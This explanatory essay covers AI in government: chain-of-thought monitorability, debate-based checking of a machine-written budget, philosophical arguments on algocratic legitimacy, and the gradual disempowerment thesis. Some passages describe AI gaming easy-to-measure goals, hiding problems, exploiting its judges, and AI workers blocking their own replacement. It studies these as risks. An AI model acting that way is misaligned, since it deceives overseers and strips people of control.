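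The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence, because some of the computation never appears in the text and reasoning that looks harmless may be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues therefore see monitoring as an additional safeguard and warn against treating a clean record as strong evidence of safety. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) similarly distinguishes the step from internal computation to written reasoning from the step between that reasoning and the monitor, and treats each as having its own limits. A monitor can misread accurate reasoning, and reasoning that is easy to read can still be an inaccurate record of the computation.

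AI systems' written reasoning may also become less useful. Training that rewards only correct answers can make it drift away from ordinary language, training that rewards reasoning that looks good can make it less accurate, and new designs may need less of it. To track such changes, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring how easily a reader can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

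In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable in this way than its predecessors, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). The paper also reports that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. An oversight law that relied on written reasoning could therefore become less effective every time an agency upgraded its software.

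Davies and Bearman want companies to publish five indicators: whether outsiders can see the model's reasoning and the relevant details of its design, whether people can read the reasoning, whether it matches what the model computed, how often the monitor misses harmful behaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor beyond watching what the model does. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one indicator, although each indicator had been published by some company. Most of the published results come from the companies' private tests. A government with enough buying power could make independent access a condition of its contracts.

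Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could provide a separate check. Researchers might test whether the parts of the written reasoning that seem important to a monitor also influence the model's internal computation. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs to become a dependable oversight tool.

### Checking a machine-written budget

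Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system to write next year's budget, with about a million separate payments. To check it, parliament has an AI critic from another supplier and a committee of members who are not economists.

The total is the easiest to check, because the method for counting primes also works for sums. If the critic disputes the total, the first system must give a total for each half of the list, and the critic says which half is wrong. After 20 such divisions they disagree about a single payment, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The payment might be €4 million for a bridge whose contract says €3 million. A committee member can settle this by reading the contract, without understanding the rest of the budget.

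People can check many other claims in a similar way. A lawyer can confirm that a law permits a payment, and a clerk can multiply the number of pensioners by the pension to find the total. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's claim only after it passes specific checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of false claims, only one false claim in a thousand should pass all three. But if all three rely on the same outdated population register, they may miss the same false claims, and as many as one in ten could pass.

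Debate is particularly useful for finding omissions, which checking the listed payments cannot reveal. As the debater did with the passport, the critic could point out that the budget contains nothing for repairing a dam whose inspection is due in March. But the critic has to notice the gap first, and parliament would need a separate debate for each disputed choice, because an argument about the dam would be little help in judging whether the school budget is sound.

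Forecasts are harder to check because the outcome is not yet known. If the system predicts that a higher fuel duty will raise €2 billion, the critic can show that the prediction assumes people will drive as much as before, but the ministry will not know what the duty raised until a year later. If parliament keeps a record of such predictions, it can learn how much to trust each system on this kind of question, and could treat even a confident forecast as little better than a guess if the system's record is poor.

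Waiting a year doesn't help with distant effects. Suppose the budget saves €200 million by closing preschools, and the system predicts that this will barely affect what the children earn at 30. By the time anyone can measure their earnings, the ministers and the software will be long gone. Even then, nobody will know what the same children would have earned with preschool. Economists can compare them with children in similar regions that kept their preschools, but the two sides could argue for a long time about whether the regions were similar enough. In such a dispute, a wrong argument may have no short rebuttal, and the committee might do best to report that it doesn't know.

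Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The same €200 million could keep a rural hospital open or lower the rent of 40,000 city households by about €400 a month for a year. Both systems may agree on how many patients would have to travel further and how many families would fall behind on rent. That can help the committee understand its options, but neither option is the correct answer. The experiments measure whether a judge moved towards the truth, and that measure doesn't apply when a judge can only move towards one side or the other.

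Training on the committee's verdicts would be risky for the same reason. When a question has a known answer, researchers can detect when a debater has learned to exploit its judges, because the judges' accuracy falls. On the hospital question, they would see only that one side had started to win more often, and could not tell whether it had found better reasons or had learned which stories about sick children persuade these members.

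The choice of judge therefore matters much more for a budget than for a mathematics problem. A farmer who lives two hours from the nearest hospital and a tenant who spends half her wages on rent could read the same debate, believe every figure in it and still vote differently, and neither would have made a mistake that a better debate could correct.

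## The argument that government nobody can understand is illegitimate

The farmer and the tenant disagree about the budget, but each can follow the other's reasons. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the health ministry lets an AI system divide its whole budget among hospitals, clinics, ambulances and prevention. After three years, about 3,000 fewer people die each year, and comparisons with similar countries suggest that the system is responsible. Then the system takes €6 million from the heart ward in a coastal town and gives most of it to dental clinics in another region. The town's doctors ask why, but the ministry and the supplier can't tell them, and neither can independent experts with full access to the system.

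Some philosophers think the ministry has no right, or only a weaker right, to impose this budget, even though it saves lives. Others think the town has no grounds for complaint beyond the loss of its heart ward.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known argument against such a system comes from John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He models it on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund sets out the case for epistocracy in order to reject it. In Danaher's version, it goes roughly like this:

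1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and we should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making by whether it reaches the better ones.
2. Every society contains a group of people who know more than the rest about which outcomes are better.
3. If there is such a group, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when its members have all or most of the power.
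4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds power.

Estlund objects that a government must justify its procedures with reasons that the people subject to them can understand and accept. Rule by experts can fail this test even when the experts are right. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state is legitimate in Estlund's sense if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. The fall in deaths can't give the ministry that permission by itself, because it is a result of the budget and not part of the process that produced the budget.

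Danaher replaces the experts with software. A government might prefer an algorithm for the same reason that it might prefer an elite, because it expects better outcomes. The algorithm doesn't have to be wiser than people in general, only better at the decision in question. Danaher then turns Estlund's objection into an argument of his own:

5. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in public decisions and to comprehend them.
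6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for people to do either.
7. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Premise 5 depends on how much people have to comprehend. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand more than a system's general purpose, though not every detail. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. Similarly, the town's residents know that the health system aims to reduce deaths, but knowing this gives them no grounds to contest the loss of their ward.

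The premise also combines two requirements, that citizens understand decisions and that they take part in them, and a government can meet one without the other. A dictator could give every region the same amount per person, which anyone can understand but citizens had no part in choosing. The health ministry could let citizens vote on the system's goals every year, and they would still not understand its allocations.

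Danaher supports premise 6 by pointing to secrecy, the difficulty of interpreting machine learning, and the way programs build on one another. The health system might get its illness forecasts from one program and its prices from another, so even someone who understood each program could struggle to follow what the two do together.

Danaher's conclusion is weaker than the word "illegitimate" suggests, because he thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures. If only outcomes mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, while a purely procedural standard could justify a plainly harmful decision as long as the process was respectful. The health system therefore gains some legitimacy by saving lives, even though being incomprehensible reduces it. Danaher offers no formula for weighing the two.

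### Why Danaher doubts the remedies

One response is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling such systems. Danaher thinks this would be hard because people rely on the technology every day and often stop noticing it. He also doubts it would be right. Switching off the health system could cause about 3,000 more deaths a year, and the human committee that replaced it might be less fair, for example by sparing the heart ward because the minister grew up in the town. Software can reproduce human biases too, as Danaher acknowledges, but careful designers may be able to reduce them.

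The other response is accommodation, which keeps the system and tries to restore people's part in its decisions. Danaher considers several ways to do this and finds problems with each. Humans could review the system's decisions, but they can't assess reasons they can't understand. A law could allow only systems that experts can interpret, but some of the benefits might disappear, and ordinary citizens would then depend on the experts. Drugs or implants that improve thinking might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but probably not the gap between people and a system that processes billions of data points. Citizens could record what officials do, but the recordings wouldn't explain the software.

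He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. He has doubts, partly because teams of people and computers did best at chess when the people deferred to the computer. This remedy has become much easier to provide since 2016, because anyone can now give a chatbot a hospital budget and ask what it means. That helps if somebody could find the reasons behind the budget, but the chatbot could only guess why the dental clinics got the money.

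Danaher thinks combining human review with enhancement is the most promising approach, though he is pessimistic about enhancement arriving in time. The review requirement would rule out the health system in its present form.

His objection to relying on experts seems too strict. He admits that people already need experts to understand many public decisions, but thinks they should stop depending on them if they can. A resident who can ask both the doctors' association and a patients' group to explain a budget isn't ruled by either of them, but she is much worse off if neither group can explain it.

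### Whether human officials are any clearer

John Zerilli and his colleagues suspect the critics of a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. Psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described by Young (2022), gives them some support. Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

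On this view, the ministry should compare the system with the committee that would otherwise divide the money. The committee's members might say they closed the ward because patient numbers were falling, when in fact a persuasive colleague had swayed them. If the ministry can learn no more about the real reasons from the committee's explanation than from a system that gives none, the system's opacity is no reason to go back to the committee and accept more deaths.

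Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the double standard argument, which he reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, since the unreliability of human decision-makers may be a reason to demand better explanations from everyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. One possible reason is that a single national system can repeat the same error in every region.

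In a more direct reply, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that an institution can explain a decision without revealing anyone's private thoughts. The committee can show the evidence it had, the rules it followed, the rationale it gave, and who authorised it to decide. Residents can use these records to challenge the closure even if a member's real motive was a grudge. They might find, for example, that the committee kept a similar ward open in a town with fewer patients.

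Zerilli and colleagues are still right that nobody should compare a real machine with imaginary officials who are perfectly candid. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, similarly considers Danaher's argument in light of evidence about what voters and policymakers know, and thinks governments still have good reasons to use algorithmic advice. If a health budget were legitimate only when most citizens understood it, hardly any budget written by humans would be legitimate. Lazar's more realistic standard is that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to get an explanation that shows whether officials are using their power properly.

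### Who owes the explanation

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on the subject. Volkov (2025) does engage with it in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, and thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. He accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of duties and of the public's rights. A minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital ward, for instance, may breach her duty to answer to parliament and deprive residents of a fair appeal. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. He concludes that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs a new argument.

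The health system's failure to explain its decisions would then not be enough to make its rule illegitimate. This is plausible if we consider only the software, since a river that floods a village owes the villagers no explanation. But the health minister chose to adopt the system and enforces its budget, so she seems to owe the town an explanation. If a minister opened a dam and flooded a village, the villagers could demand her reasons, and she couldn't reply that water has no duties. Volkov's argument is harder to answer if no person or institution is in charge any more.

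*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats opacity as a more direct defect because it ties legitimacy to whether people can recognise power as rightful. It argues that even accurate decisions will seem arbitrary if people can't tell why a system made them, though it doesn't require officials to be able to analyse every output in detail. But people may happily recognise a system's power as rightful if it keeps them alive. Survey support for AI rule also changes with the wording of the question, so it would be an unstable basis for a right to govern.

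Lazar distinguishes between whether someone uses power for good ends, whether they use it by proper procedures, and whether they have the right to use it at all. The fall in deaths helps the minister only with the first. Lazar argues that the other two require publicity, which means that citizens must be able to find out whether the government meets these standards. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by has no way of knowing that he has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

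The minister therefore owes explanations to all citizens, not just to the patients of the closed ward. Lazar wants her to explain which rules and data the model uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether its decisions stay the same when the data change slightly, and who is responsible for those decisions. He doesn't ask her to describe the model's mathematics.

Engineers could partly test whether the decision is arbitrary without understanding the system's reasoning. Suppose they train ten versions on the same data, and all ten reduce deaths by the same amount. If only four close the heart ward, the closure was largely a matter of chance, and the town could reasonably ask the ministry to choose a version that keeps the ward open. If all ten close it, the decision looks less arbitrary, although nobody yet knows the reason for it.

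Lazar also wants decisions to rest on the right reasons, and the health system fails this requirement because nobody can find its reasons. He compares a society that relies on such a system to someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and happens to do well. That person has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison slightly favours his argument, since the horoscope follower succeeds by luck and the health system doesn't. But a person who always obeyed a reliable oracle would also give up some control.

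Lazar goes too far when he claims that people who can't tell whether their rulers treat them as equals are not being treated as equals. It seems the system could give the town the same consideration as the capital even if nobody could prove it. His argument needs only the weaker claim that residents have no protection if the system doesn't treat them equally.

### Good results and democratic approval

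A pure instrumentalist, who thinks that outcomes alone make a government legitimate, would approve of the health system as long as it saved more lives than the alternatives. Medicine seems to support this position, since many patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand.

Lazar replies that patients accept such drugs because researchers have tested them in trials, because they trust their doctors, and because the doctor and the patient want the same thing. Algorithmic government often lacks all of these. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another offence, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

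The health ministry could test the system better by introducing it in twenty of the country's forty regions, chosen by lot, and comparing deaths with the other twenty. But the town loses its heart ward mainly for other people's benefit and can't opt out, whereas the patient takes the drug for her own benefit and can refuse it. Residents could also learn little from the national figures about how the cut affected their town. If about 60 residents normally die of heart disease each year, chance alone will typically move that number up or down by seven or eight, so six extra deaths caused by the cut would be hard to detect in a single year.

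Danaher and Lazar both deny that good results are enough to make a government legitimate. Lazar thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. An instrumentalist can answer that this view is harder to defend to the families of 3,000 people who would die next year without the system than in a thought experiment about a dictator.

Democratic approval might justify the system where results alone do not. Suppose a party publishes the system's record, admits that nobody can explain its allocations, and wins an election on a promise to keep it for four years. Citizens already accept some decisions without reasons. English juries convict people without explaining why, and some schools allocate places by lottery. People accept juries partly because the trial takes place in public and the defendant can appeal, and they accept lotteries because they know everyone has the same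 chance.

Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent, which is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to and which they must be able to withdraw. Voters in this election would know the goal, the record, who is responsible and that they won't be given reasons, much as a patient can join a drug trial knowing that nobody will tell her which treatment she received. If they could also vote the system out, and the ministry kept enough staff to replace it, their approval would count for a lot.

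It would not settle the town's complaint, because a national majority can outvote a town of 30,000 people every time. The residents could appeal, but without knowing why the system cut the ward, they would have trouble showing that it had made a mistake. They could only show that the loss was serious and ask for an exception. Laws that require agencies to give reasons are partly meant to keep people out of this position.

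### When the ruler is far more capable

So far the health system has been better than people at one task, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a system that is far better than any human institution at most of the work of government. He argues that political theory has always assumed cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Citizens must be able to follow a government's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions, and Rost thinks all three depend on that similarity.

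Rost tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligent system with limited powers, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. People can override or dissolve it and must renew its mandate regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. He finds that even this arrangement fails structurally on four of his six criteria. The system could keep expanding beyond its mandate because it does everything better than its rivals, and its breakdown could be catastrophic because so much depends on it. He thinks better institutions might solve these two problems, for example by using several systems that check one another. He argues that the other two failures, on legitimacy and domination (subjection to a power that one can't effectively contest), would need new political theory. He thinks technical progress might solve the problems with the remaining two criteria, accountability and the ability to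 correct the system.

He distinguishes reasoning that people can't currently access from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of the first. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it at sentencing, with warnings about its limits, but not to let it determine the sentence. Its developer kept the program secret, but it is a simple statistical model, so disclosure could have solved much of the problem. Disclosure would not help with the health system if humans really can't understand its reasons.

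Ordinary citizens can't follow many expert decisions either, and Rost uses central banks to show how governments deal with this. Few voters understand the models behind an interest rate, but they can see whether prices are rising too fast. Legislators can question the bank's governor with help from their own economists, and politicians can appoint a different governor. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that under a superintelligent system they would all weaken together, because each requires overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves.

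The gap between experts and laypeople is therefore only partly a fair comparison. A voter who doesn't understand the central bank can study economics, or listen to economists who disagree with the bank and want to prove it wrong. She doesn't have to trust one expert, because the experts check each other. The coastal town has no such help, because the independent experts who examined the health system understood it no better than the residents did. Even if other AI systems could check it, citizens would still have to decide whether to trust those systems.

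But a large gap in ability doesn't make every decision incomprehensible. Suppose the health system searched millions of records in a way that no person could repeat, and found that untreated gum infections in the other region were causing fatal heart infections. Doctors could then test that claim, and the town could understand why the dental clinics needed the money. Rost argues that a superintelligent system would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people can follow. That may be true of how it finds an answer, but people may still be able to check the answer. Lazar would add that the ministry needs to know whether gum infections were the system's actual reason.

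Rost thinks an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz may offer the best route to legitimacy. Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost doubts that people could judge the record of a superintelligent system. The system might influence the measures they use to judge it, and it alone might be able to tell whether those measures reflect what people value.

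This is a real danger in health care. A system that has to reduce deaths could take money from hip replacements and pain relief, which rarely save lives, and its record would keep improving. But Rost overstates how helpless people would be, because a woman who has waited three years for a new hip can tell that the measure leaves something out. Harms that are spread thinly over many people or take decades to appear would be much harder to notice.

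Rost also considers the objection that his test is circular. His criteria come from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and contest their government, so a ruler beyond human understanding seems certain to fail. He replies that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failure reveals an assumption in the theories. His reply shows that the criteria are useful, but it won't persuade an instrumentalist who never accepted them. Rost concedes that a theory based purely on outcomes might reach a more favourable verdict, though he thinks such a theory would have a lot to prove.

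By his argument, the health system isn't necessarily illegitimate, because it does only one job and people can still count deaths. Rost suggests using systems whose reasoning people can't understand only where people can judge the outcomes. A health budget may qualify if the ministry also measures pain, disability and waiting times. A system that divided money between hospitals, schools and the police would be much harder to defend this way, because people would first have to agree how many school places are worth one heart ward.

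## How states could gradually stop depending on their citizens

The health minister may be unable to explain her budget to the coastal town, but she still needs the people who live there. They pay taxes, work in her clinics and serve in the police, and her government would be in trouble if enough people like them stopped cooperating. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people in large part because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. Officials, companies and ordinary people would hand work to machines one task at a time, usually for good reasons, until people could no longer change course.

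### Christiano's earlier version

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a similar decline. It starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign can find out by trial and error what makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the kind of society Bob wants. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. Machine learning should widen the gap between how well we can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can try a huge number of strategies. A system rewarded for reducing reported burglaries might learn that a longer complaint form reduces reports as much as more patrols would.

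Christiano expects something similar to happen to legislation. AI would help produce laws that seem to solve people's problems, and eventually the easiest way to do this would be to make the problems harder to see. People could improve the measures for a while, but in time that too would become too complicated for them. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer. *What failure looks like* allows that some countries might slow the process, but predicts that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

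In a comment on the post, Christiano explained that he was describing what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. His median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose control even if every system did the job its owners gave it.

### Why governments need people

People influence the state deliberately when they vote, sue, protest or go on strike. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they also influence it without trying to. A government that wants revenue has to let people earn money, so it has a reason to provide schools, roads and courts that enforce contracts. The researchers think this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever done without it.

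Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers built more responsive states because they needed taxes and soldiers. Industry needed educated workers and armies needed motivated recruits, which gave governments reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think a similar need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations after their autocratic rulers invested in education. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police, and some of them may refuse an order or join a coup.

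Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, and several Gulf states depend on foreign workers who cannot vote, so being needed does not by itself give people power. They must also be able to withhold what the ruler needs without suffering too much for it. Many citizens of democracies can do that, partly because earlier generations won the right to strike and organise.

AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens' cooperation. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the companies that own them, and collecting tax from ten companies takes much less public cooperation than collecting it from ten million workers. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, a government has less reason to fear that soldiers will refuse to fire on their neighbours. If AI interprets and applies the law, fewer officials will be able to make an exception for a family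 when a rule leads to an absurd result.

That last protection was already weak, since the Australian agency carried on after Colleen Taylor objected, and the Dutch agency did the same after Sandra Palmen objected. But Palmen's memo later showed what the Dutch agency had known, and an office without people like her would have had no such record.

### Why officials would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for governments to let AI systems replace human officials. AI administrators can work day and night and apply a new regulation almost at once. They don't build a following of their own or resist orders for reasons of conscience, so rulers may find them easier to control. And countries compete, so a government that keeps slower humans in charge of its defence or economy may fall behind one that uses AI.

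The argument from competition depends on how much a country loses by keeping humans in control. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one requires people to approve all important public decisions. If this permanently lowers its output by 1 per cent, voters may accept the loss. If it lowers annual growth from 3 per cent to 2, the country's economy will be about a quarter smaller than its rival's after 30 years, and its voters may give up the requirement. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which is more likely. The pressure to give up human control is probably strongest in air defence and cybersecurity, where a minute's delay can matter, and much weaker in schools, where letting people choose the history curriculum won't cause a country to lose a war.

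They expect the result to look quite good at first. Crime and petty corruption might fall while public services improved. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards would still meet, but they would need other AI systems to understand what they were overseeing, and human reviewers already struggle with much simpler tasks. Elections would continue, but if the government and the opposition relied on similar systems for their budgets, a change of government might have little effect on the budget.

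The paper also describes a more extreme outcome, in which the state pursues its own survival, people can't follow the law without a machine's help, and officials treat human involvement as a security risk. This part is much more speculative. A state that no longer needs its citizens might neglect them, but the claim that it would turn against them needs a further argument.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still meet this definition. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained how people might become unable to regain influence. If they delegate their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they may have no alternative to those workers, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Parliament might still have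 the legal power to repeal the arrangement, as it did with the sixty-variable tax formula, but have nobody to carry out the repeal.

### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let people use one part of society to correct another can also carry influence in the wrong direction. Voters can regulate companies and newspapers can expose ministers, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

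Workers have received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of that output. If AI replaces much human work, households will have less money relative to the companies that own the machines. Those companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. Looser rules then lead to more automation and higher profits.

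Culture adds to the problem because it influences what people want from the economy and the state. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once machines can write, select and spread ideas too. People who get most of their news and company from AI might come to support giving it more power.

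*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the starting point, because people form their political values there. It claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence is mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months, and found no detectable change in how polarised those users were.

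Attempts to solve one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every unemployed adult €1,500 a month. This prevents poverty, but the government can later threaten to stop paying people who join illegal protests, and it can decide which protests are illegal. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who no longer have economic power must now rely entirely on the state to treat them well.

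### When wages stop paying for the state

A simplified example shows which incentives would change. In an imaginary democracy, taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of state revenue. Thirty years later they provide 10 per cent, because AI companies pay most of the tax. This could happen whether workers become poorer or their wages stay the same while the rest of the economy grows. The amounts in the table are invented and are given in billions of euros a year, adjusted for inflation.

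| | Today | Later, if wages halve | Later, if wages hold steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| From wages | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| From AI companies | 0 | 210 | 420 |
| From other sources | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Share from wages | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 5% | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share of annual revenue lost if nobody pays wage tax for a month | 5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

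Suppose a training programme costs €2 billion a year and raises wages by 5 per cent. Today the extra tax it brings in more than covers its cost. Thirty years later, that is still true if wages have held steady, even though taxes on wages now provide only a tenth of government revenue. The programme no longer covers its cost if wages have halved. The government's financial reason to invest in people therefore depends on how much they earn, not on the share of revenue that comes from taxing their wages.

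Citizens' bargaining power depends on their share of tax revenue. A month-long tax strike would be a serious problem for the government today, but in either future it would cost less than 1 per cent of the year's revenue. Meanwhile, AI companies' bargaining power would grow. If the largest one paid a third of all AI taxes, it could threaten to move abroad and take 23 per cent of the state's revenue with it, which would give ministers a strong reason to listen to it.

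Other incentives would stay the same. Everyone would still have a vote, and a minister who closed a popular hospital could still lose her seat. Pensioners already pay little tax on wages and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that people can keep political power after the state stops needing their work. It is not conclusive, because pensioners can say they have paid for their benefits, and their working children expect to need the same benefits one day.

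With three times the revenue, the government could also afford much more, such as keeping the coastal town's heart ward open without closing anything else. A government that doesn't need its citizens may still treat them generously because doing so is cheap. Voters could be very satisfied with it, but they would have more to fear if it stopped wanting to be generous.

### The comparison with oil states

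Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, which get their money from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. They say such states can act more independently of their people and use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. They don't test this comparison, and researchers disagree about it.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can't show what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil. They followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally lead to dictatorship.

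Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the profits, and a country whose AI profits go to foreign shareholders would have little in common with modern Saudi Arabia, where the state controls the oil industry.

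There is better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it brings down established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is, while Venezuela's weaker democracy broke down when oil was its main source of income. Judging by oil states, new democracies have more cause for concern than old ones. But the comparison may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks.

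Two economic models from 2026 suggest that many governments would not become rich in the first place. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses tax data from all 27 EU countries to estimate how automation would affect public budgets. In its main version, output and wages both rise, but workers' share of income falls, which erodes the tax base. Public services also become relatively more expensive, which strains the budget further unless the government lets them shrink as a share of the economy. A government in this position would still badly need workers' taxes.

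*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes countries that own AI from countries that import it. In the simulation, much of the lasting profit leaves the importing country as licence fees. Taxes on corporations, robots or computing largely miss this money, and only a levy in the country where the income arises captures it. Without such a levy, the importing country loses tax revenue, and foreigners gradually come to own its capital. Its citizens might lose influence because their government is too poor and dependent to do what they voted for, which is almost the opposite of the oil-state problem.

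There is also little evidence yet that governments depend less on people because of AI. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. These counts show rapid adoption, but a tool that summarises emails counts the same as one that decides claims. They also don't show whether an agency could still do the work without AI. The US transport department lost lawyers while it was planning to draft rules with Gemini, which is more informative on that point but is only one case.

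### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Several AI safety researchers have objected, mostly in online discussions of the paper, that this kind of disempowerment requires misaligned AI. They argue that if AI systems did what people wanted, a minister could ask one whether a reform would leave her successors without real control. If the answer was yes, the system would tell her, and she would choose a different reform. Company shareholders could do the same. Very few people might end up with power, but people would still hold it.

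One author replied that government AI would probably serve the government as an institution, not any individual in it. Prime ministers and chief executives already spend much of their time doing what their organisations and rivals require. He added that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend them. A critic answered that English kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I knew what Parliament was taking from him and fought a war over it.

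The critics are right that the paper needs to explain why people who can still give orders would never order the machines to give control back. Competition and persuasion by AI are two possible reasons. But even if the critics are right about everything, most citizens would get little comfort from it, because someone whose vote no longer matters has lost their say in government whether a dozen shareholders hold the power or nobody does.

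Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, objected for a different reason in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought a partial loss of control would be unstable. People who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer do that would soon lose almost everything else. On this view, a long decline in which elections continue but change little is unlikely.

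A popular remedy is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI control, has recommended it, and Kulveit and colleagues include a version among their own proposals. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a member of Kulveit's group argues that it would help but not be enough. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Today, a person who sues a large company faces human lawyers, and her own lawyer may outsmart them. With AI, she might have a cheap model against one running on far more computing power. The company's systems could also share information and coordinate more easily than millions of separate assistants with different aims.

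He admits there is no good theory of how bargaining between unequal AI systems would turn out, and says his group had to cut back its experiments on the question for lack of money, so his prediction is a reasonable guess. He concludes that people would need a state committed to protecting their power. A reader suggested that the government give every citizen an equally capable representative and have all the representatives debate in an enormous parliament. That would remove the advantage of money, but citizens would have to trust the government that ran the system.

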